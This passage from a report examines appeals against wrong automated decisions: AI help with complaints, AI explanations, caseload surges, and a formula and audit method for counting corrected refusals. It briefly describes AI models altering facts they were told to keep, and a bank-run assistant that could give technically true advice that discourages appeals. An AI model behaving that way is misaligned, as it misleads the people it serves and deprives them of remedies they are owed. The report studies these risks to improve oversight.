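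Presentation may matter less when software decides. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had AI models rewrite financial complaints in 36 styles typical of people of different ages, places, education and social class. Three AI systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment. Styles typical of older, better-educated and better-off people did slightly better, but the share receiving money never differed by more than half a percentage point. Changing a relevant fact, such as by adding a documented bank error, had 49 to 387 times as much effect as style. However, two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, which is a lot given that the systems were told that about 3% of complaints usually lead to payment.

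An assistant may therefore help people more by asking for facts than by improving their prose. Better-off and better-educated people are more likely to ask explicitly for a refund and attach evidence, according to an analysis of nearly two million complaints summarised in Public Citizen's *Study finds the average successful complaint to the CFPB complaint database*. An assistant can ask every user what they want the bank to do and which documents they have.

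### An explanation that feels clear

People can also ask an assistant to explain a chart a deployer has sent them. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel tested this with 128 people in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026). Participants saw seven charts about AI predictions, including one on credit risk, both with and without an explanation written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanations raised average agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01.

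Neither result shows that people understood the charts. The main measures were ratings, not questions with right answers, and in the experiments described earlier such ratings often did not match test results. A rise in trust is an improvement only if the trust is warranted, which the ratings cannot show.

The explanations may also have raised trust by praising the technology. The researchers instructed the model to present each chart as a decision support tool, to include any relevant gains in accuracy, and to finish with how the chart helps users. Beside a heatmap of a circuit board, the model wrote that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which could increase a reader's trust in the system without helping them understand what the colours meant.

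Truss and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may give people only the illusion of understanding, and they recommend testing whether people understand it and can spot errors. A simple test of the bank's letter would be to ask readers which figure they would dispute and what would prove it wrong.

### Checking the assistant's work

Someone who uses an assistant to write an appeal still has to check it. In POZ's *AI vs AI*, Shachar of Harvard Law School warns that lay people can find it hard to tell whether an AI is doing good work or making things up. An assistant can also alter facts the person gave it. Priest instructed models to keep every fact in their rewrites. Two other AI models then checked a sample of rewrites by GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. One flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of the rewrites, and the other did so in 11.7%. Newer models probably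 make fewer such changes.

Legal questions are harder to check because the answer may depend on a rule the person has never seen. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about AI laws and policies from a library of 3,653 documents. It found 83.0% of the relevant passages on average across 360 test questions, and 99.1% on an existing test with a fixed set of documents. The gap suggests that applicants will get better help if they give an assistant the letter and the bank's lending terms than if they ask it what the law says, though the tests differ in other ways and finding a passage doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

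Links to sources help only if people follow them. When 24 people who knew little about two AI bills used the system, the citations made its answers seem well founded, but people rarely checked the sources. According to New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026), the report on the UK survey warns that a friendly, validating tone can make chatbots more prone to mistakes and reinforce false beliefs. Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* reports that some users wanted emotional support as well as legal help, which may make the advice less reliable.

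The kitchen loan appeal avoids most of these risks. The applicant can check its two amounts and its one claim, that the loan is repaid, against the letter and their own statements. It cites no law, so the applicant has no legal argument to verify. Deployers can make AI-drafted appeals safer by asking only for facts and documents. An adviser can check the rest. New Law Journal reports that chatbot users in the UK survey were more likely than others to seek further help from Citizens Advice or a legal advice charity.

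### Who gains

Many of the people who most need help with a letter are the least likely to ask a chatbot, and someone who has never used a smartphone cannot photograph the letter for it. Users in the UK survey were more often young, male and employed, while older adults and people outside the labour market have lower skills on average.

Evidence from American complaints is more hopeful. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found that AI use was slightly more common in complaints from areas with fewer graduates, although rural areas used it less than cities. The data, described in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), cover 687,241 complaints up to August 2024. They record education only by area, so graduates in those areas may have written the AI-assisted complaints. Shin and colleagues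 found that early use was concentrated in places where more people speak a language other than English at home. They also estimated that, without AI, the people who used it would have been less likely than others to get a remedy.

All these people had already managed to file a complaint online, so the data leave out anyone who gave up earlier. The 128-person study is an equally poor guide to adults with low skills, because about 89% of its participants had a bachelor's or master's degree and 95% used AI at least weekly. Measuring how much an assistant would help adults at Level 1 in literacy would require a trial that recruits them and counts correct appeals.

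Until then, it makes sense for a helper to use the assistant, such as the adviser from the previous section, who spends four hours on each case and handles 350 a year. If an assistant cut that to two and a half hours by summarising letters and drafting appeals, the adviser could handle 560 cases a year, including those of clients who never go online. Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators build AI writing help into their complaint forms, which would reach people who use the form but not a chatbot.

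### When many more people appeal

If assistants let people write appeals with almost no effort, reviewers may receive more than they can read. Several British and German bodies have reported sharp rises in cases (Schmitz and colleagues; Guy and Tomlinson, 2026, *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*; Scottish Legal News, *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*; Loc, 2026, *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*).

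| Body | Change | Who links it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial review in England and Wales (court challenges to public bodies) | 2,630 claims in the first half of 2026, against 3,647 in all of 2025 | The judge in charge "suspects" it |
| UK employment tribunals | Claims up 39% in a year, with a backlog of 64,000 | Judges |
| UK Property Ombudsman | Complaints up more than 50% between the first halves of 2024 and 2026 | The ombudsman, among other causes |
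| Some German social courts | Caseload up 55% in 2025 | The courts |

None of these figures proves that AI caused the rise. The Property Ombudsman also points to new housing law and greater awareness of rights, and Guy and Tomlinson note that judicial review numbers rise and fall for many reasons. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in 11 jurisdictions, but they included only surges that officials or another reputable source had blamed on AI, and some of these began before ChatGPT existed. The UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman has more direct evidence. It told a House of Commons committee that it can see the use of AI tools in its own casework.

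So few people appeal now that more appeals are not a problem in themselves. Many of the additional appeals may come from people who would previously have accepted a wrong refusal. But even justified appeals cause delays if the number of reviewers stays the same.

Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to cope by either holding down demand or increasing capacity. Fees, in-person appointments and limits on the number of requests work fastest, but they also keep out people with little money or time. Limits on the number of requests also don't stop people from sending longer letters.

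A better form can deal with both the extra appeals and the longer letters that AI assistants produce. Suppose a bank gets 300 appeals a month and spends half an hour on each, or 150 hours in total. If assistants triple the number of appeals and the longer letters take 40 minutes each to read, the total rises to 600 hours. A form that lists the loans and asks for one tick and one document might take ten minutes to review, which would bring the total for 900 appeals back to 150 hours.

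Deployers may instead use AI to answer the AI-written appeals. One danger, as Priest's results show, is that the same facts can get a different answer when the wording changes. Rewriting every complaint in one standard style before the decision removed 87% to 94% of the gaps by education and social class in GPT-4o-mini's decisions. But it reversed two of the gaps in another system, and it did not make individual decisions more stable. Software can safely sort appeals and match documents to loans, but a person should decide whether to reject an appeal. Colorado's August draft went further and barred automated systems from assisting a human review.

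### An assistant supplied by the deployer

The bank could offer its own assistant, which could see the list of loans and find the error at once. But the bank also writes the assistant's instructions and saves money when fewer people appeal. The assistant could give the applicant truthful advice to pay 72 a month less without checking whether the listed loans are right. The applicant might then feel well informed and not look for other advice.

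Providers of outside assistants have interests too. A company that charges per case gains from encouraging hopeless appeals, and Schmitz and colleagues compare such services to the claims firms that already send compensation claims in bulk for a share of the payout. A regulator or publicly funded advice centre has less to gain from encouraging or discouraging appeals, but it would need the bank's data to do the job as well.

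The bank could let applicants download the list of loans and the other inputs to the score in a format that any assistant can read, so that they can choose who helps them. If the bank also runs its own assistant, a regulator can test it with invented customers whose records contain an error about a repaid loan, and count how often the assistant finds the error, tells the customer about the right to appeal and gives the phone number of an independent adviser.

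## Estimating how many wrong decisions get corrected

A bank that adds a tick box, an adviser's phone number or an AI assistant to its appeals process will want to know whether it now corrects more of its wrong refusals. It cannot tell from the number of appeals or the share that succeed, because both leave out people who were wrongly refused and never appealed.

### The formula

Call a refusal wrong if the deployer's own rules, applied to the true facts, would have led to a different result. Then:

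Share of wrong decisions corrected = F × A × R

- F is the share of wrongly refused people who find out about the decision, and that they can challenge it, while there is still time.
- A is the share of those people who get an appeal in.
- R is the share of those appeals in which the review overturns the decision.

All three terms count only people whose decision was wrong, so R differs from a published success rate, which covers everyone who appeals. Suppose 250 people appeal and the bank's decision was wrong for 100 of them. If the bank changes 80 of the wrong decisions and none of the others, the published success rate is 32%, but R is 80%.

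R should also count only corrections that reach the person. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) explains that people who win an appeal in American unemployment insurance receive money only for the weeks they kept claiming while the refusal stood. Some don't know this and stop claiming, so they get no money even if they win.

A count of real appeals already leaves out everyone who failed to understand the letter, show the error or file, so the formula should not include the shares of adults at each PIAAC skill level. Multiplying by the 47% or so who could handle the bank's appeal procedure alone would remove the same people twice. The skill shares are useful for guessing A before an appeal route opens, when there are no appeals to count.

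### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 people and notifies all of them, so F is 100%. Of these, 100 appeal and the review overturns 80 refusals, so A is 10% and R is 80%. The bank has corrected 8% of its wrong refusals.

| Change | Appeals from wrongly refused people | Refusals overturned | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 8% |
| The review catches every error | 100 | 100 | 10% |
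| Twice as many people appeal | 200 | 160 | 16% |
| Twice as many appeal, but only half of the extra appeals succeed | 200 | 130 | 13% |
| 300 of the 1,000 never get a notice | 70 | 56 | 5.6% |

Perfect review adds only two percentage points, because the 900 people who did not appeal would get no review. Doubling the appeals adds more, provided that over 20 of the 100 extra appeals succeed. At a bank whose reviewers overturned only 20 of the 100 appealed refusals, perfect review would add more, raising the share corrected from 2% to 10%, while doubling the appeals would raise it to 4%. A deployer should therefore work on the smallest of the three terms first, unless a larger one is much cheaper to improve.

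### Repairing a shared fault

Now suppose that 600 of the 1,000 wrong refusals have the same cause, a monthly update from one lender that leaves out closed loans. About 60 of the 100 appeals would involve this fault. If the bank repairs it for every customer it affected, all 600 get the right answer, including the roughly 540 who never appealed. With 8% of the other 400 corrected on appeal, the total is 632 corrected refusals, or 63%.

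In general, if S is the share of wrong decisions that come from faults the deployer finds and repairs for everyone, the share corrected is S + (1 − S) × F × A × R. In this example S is 60%, and no plausible improvement to the appeal form would have as large an effect.

Real errors do cluster, though not always so neatly. O'Rourke reports that in Georgia in 2023, wrong records of past wages accounted for 98% of the errors in refusals of unemployment benefits based on low earnings. Many different employers may have misreported those wages, so there might be no single fault to repair. But the state could show every claimant the wages it has on file before refusing a claim, just as the bank could show its list of loans.

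### Corrections in American benefits and insurance

Using the formula on a real system requires knowing how many refusals were wrong, including those that nobody appealed. The US Department of Labor estimates this for unemployment benefits. In a pilot in 1997 and 1998, five states drew random samples of about 200 refusals of each of three kinds. Trained investigators read the files, then contacted claimants and employers for missing facts. The table uses results from *The Incidence and Cost of Wrongfully Denied Unemployment Benefits* (Woodbury and Vroman, 2001), and its last two columns are calculated from those results.

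| Reason for refusal | Refusals that were wrong | Wrong refusals that people appealed | Wrong refusals overturned on appeal | Wrong refusals corrected by any means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned too little before losing the job | 16.0% | None | None | 30% |
| Quit, or dismissed for misconduct | 8.7% | About 28% | About 18% | 26% |
| Not available for work, or broke a reporting rule | 15.0% | Under 9% | About 3% | 14% |

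The middle row gives real inputs for the formula. F is 100% if everyone received the refusal, A is 28%, and R is 65%, since 15 of the 23 appeals against wrong refusals had succeeded. Another 99 appeals in the last two rows were still pending, but only five of them concerned wrong refusals.

The first row has no successful appeals but the highest share of corrections, all of which came from the agencies' own checks. Many of the errors came from employers' wage reports, which a claimant who is told only "insufficient earnings" has little reason to suspect.

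The pilot also gives some evidence that people with good cases were somewhat more likely to appeal, though most of them still did not. Among people refused for quitting or misconduct, about 28% of those with wrong refusals appealed, compared with roughly 16% of those with correct ones. For the last group the difference was much smaller, about 9% compared with 7%.

Of the 39 successful appeals over quitting or misconduct, 24 overturned refusals that the investigators considered correct, which casts doubt on their re-check. The appeal officers may have been generous, or they may have heard evidence that the investigators missed. If the investigators were wrong in many of these cases, more refusals were wrong than the table shows.

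The department now requires these checks every year in nearly all states, with at least 150 refusals of each kind per state. In 2023 the national error rates for the three kinds were 11.3%, 11.1% and 12.9%, in the order the table lists them. According to O'Rourke, the rates have mostly been between 10% and 15% since 2011. Errors have not clearly fallen after more than a decade of measuring, so someone also needs the duty and the money to act on the results.

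#### Medicare Advantage

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had experts review a random sample of 250 prior authorization refusals that 15 large private insurers in Medicare Advantage had issued in one week of June 2019. In *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), HHS OIG reported that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

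In 2019 people appealed 7.5% of refusals, and insurers reversed about four in five of those, or 6% of all refusals. Since 13% of refusals were wrong, insurers corrected less than half of the wrong ones, even if every reversal corrected an error. The true share is probably lower, because insurers reversed some refusals after receiving new documents from the doctor, rather than because they had made an error.

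Without a re-check of the refusals that nobody appealed, estimates of how many wrong refusals get corrected vary widely. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, from June 2026, covers requests for admission to nursing facilities. People appealed 18% of the refusals and insurers reversed 95% of those, or about 17 of every 100 refusals. If 95% of the 82 that nobody appealed were also wrong, insurers corrected 18% of their wrong refusals. If 13% of the 82 were wrong, as in the 2019 sample of all kinds of care, they corrected about 62%.

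In a similar case, about a third of patients appealed refusals of long-term hospital or rehabilitation care. Writing for the American Medical Association's news service, Henry concludes in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* that many others missed treatment they would probably have won on appeal. That may be true, but we can't work out how many from the success rate of those who appealed.

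#### Food benefits

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) measures part of F for SNAP, the American food benefit. According to USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, 17% of states' decisions to refuse, stop or suspend the benefit in 2023 were inaccurate. In 7% of cases the state sent no notice, and 15% of notices were not specific, clear or understandable.

The headline figure is much higher, at 44.5%, because it also counts late letters and procedural mistakes. It is therefore not the share of wrong refusals. In 2024 it ranged from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025).

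These American figures show that the measurement is possible, but not how often automated decisions are wrong, because none of them separates refusals by software from refusals by staff.

### Testing whether people understand the notice

An auditor of the bank's appeal process could start by testing whether people understand the letter. Participants would get the real letter and invented bank statements, one of which shows that the kitchen loan is repaid. The auditor would ask them to identify the appeal deadline, the reason for the refusal, the figure that looks wrong and the evidence that would prove it wrong.

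At least half of a sample of 200 should have low foundational skills. The auditor would have to measure skills directly with a short reading and numeracy test, because education is a poor guide to them. The auditor would also have to recruit at places such as job centres and adult classes, because paid survey sites attract few people who struggle to read. Some participants should work alone and others with whatever help they normally use, including an AI assistant.

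Some questions should have no answer in the letter, such as whether the repaid loan lowered the score of 48. Every question should include the option "cannot tell from this letter", so that the option doesn't reveal which questions are unanswerable. Xuan and colleagues asked both types of question about each explanation they tested, and found that people who did well on the answerable ones were no better at noticing what an explanation left out. Good results on one type therefore don't show that people would do well on the other.

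They also asked people how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. The bank should do the same, because people who misread something but feel sure they understood it are unlikely to ask for help. It should also report the results for people with low skills separately, although with 100 of them the margin of error is about ten percentage points.

### Counting where people drop out

The next test needs only the bank's own records. In the same illustrative example, suppose the bank made 10,000 refusals in a year, including the 1,000 wrong ones.

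| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Refused and notified | 10,000 |
| Opened the appeal page or phoned | 1,200 |
| Started an appeal | 500 |
| Sent it in on time | 250 |
| Had the decision changed | 80 |

The largest drop is at the first stage, but it is hard to interpret because most of the 8,800 people who did nothing had received a correct refusal, and some may have read the letter, understood it and rightly chose not to appeal. The 250 people who started an appeal but never sent it are a clearer warning, because they wanted to challenge the decision. The bank could phone a few dozen of them and ask what stopped them. Breaking down each stage by age, language and phone or web use would show whether some groups drop out more than others.

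Deployers rarely publish enough for outsiders to estimate how many wrong decisions get corrected. American insurers post their prior authorisation figures only as percentages, without the number of requests or refusals, according to *Payers ranked by prior authorization denial rates* (Becker's Payer Issues). *Public prior authorization data short on insight* (Becker's Hospital Review) adds that insurers need not give reasons for refusals, so nobody can check the decisions against the insurers' coverage policies.

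### Re-checking refusals that nobody appealed

The first two tests can show where a route is difficult, but only a re-check of refusals that nobody appealed can show how many errors it misses. The American programmes suggest a procedure:

1. After the appeal deadline, draw refusals at random from the deployer's full log, including any for which it sent no letter. Mix in some approvals, so that the reviewers do not know how each case ended.
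2. Give the cases to people who do not work on the system, and hide the original result.
3. Show each affected person the facts on file and ask what is wrong or missing. If they don't reply, check with other sources, such as the lender, instead of dropping the case.
4. Decide the case again, and record whether the outcome was wrong or only the stated reason.
5. Have a second reviewer repeat some of the cases, to see how often two careful people disagree.
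6. Correct every wrong refusal, trace its cause and search for other cases with the same cause.

Step 3 matters most for errors like the kitchen loan, which do not show up in the bank's file. In 2023, American investigators judged that the state agency could not have detected 45% of the wrong refusals for low earnings through its normal procedures.

The sample should be random because wrong refusals are hard to predict. Woodbury and Vroman found that claimants' age, schooling and other traits did little to predict which refusals were wrong, except among refusals for low earnings. In that group, the main exception was claims that combined wages from two states, where a refusal was about 44 percentage points more likely to be wrong. An auditor can add cases from a group known to have more errors, as long as they are kept separate from the random sample.

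In the example, 9,750 refusals were not appealed. If the auditor re-checks 400 of them and finds 37 wrong, or 9.25%, that rate implies about 900 wrong refusals among the 9,750. The auditor also re-checks the 170 appeals that the bank rejected and finds 20 that should have succeeded. Adding these 20 and the 80 refusals that the bank overturned gives a total of about 1,000 wrong refusals, of which the bank corrected 8%. Because of chance in the sample of 400, the true figure could be from about 6% to 11%. The estimate is precise enough to show that most wrong refusals go uncorrected, but not to detect a small improvement from one year to the next.

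The work required is moderate. The pilot paid for two investigators in each state to examine 600 refusals in about a year. At that pace, one person could examine 400 in about 16 months. Checking a list of loans should be quicker than interviewing employers.

Making the re-check independent is harder. In the American unemployment programme, state agencies investigate their own refusals, although the federal government sets the method. A bank that audits itself also has a reason to find few errors. Its regulator could draw the sample and decide some of the cases again. Any reviewer would apply the bank's existing 40% limit, so the result cannot show whether that limit is justified.
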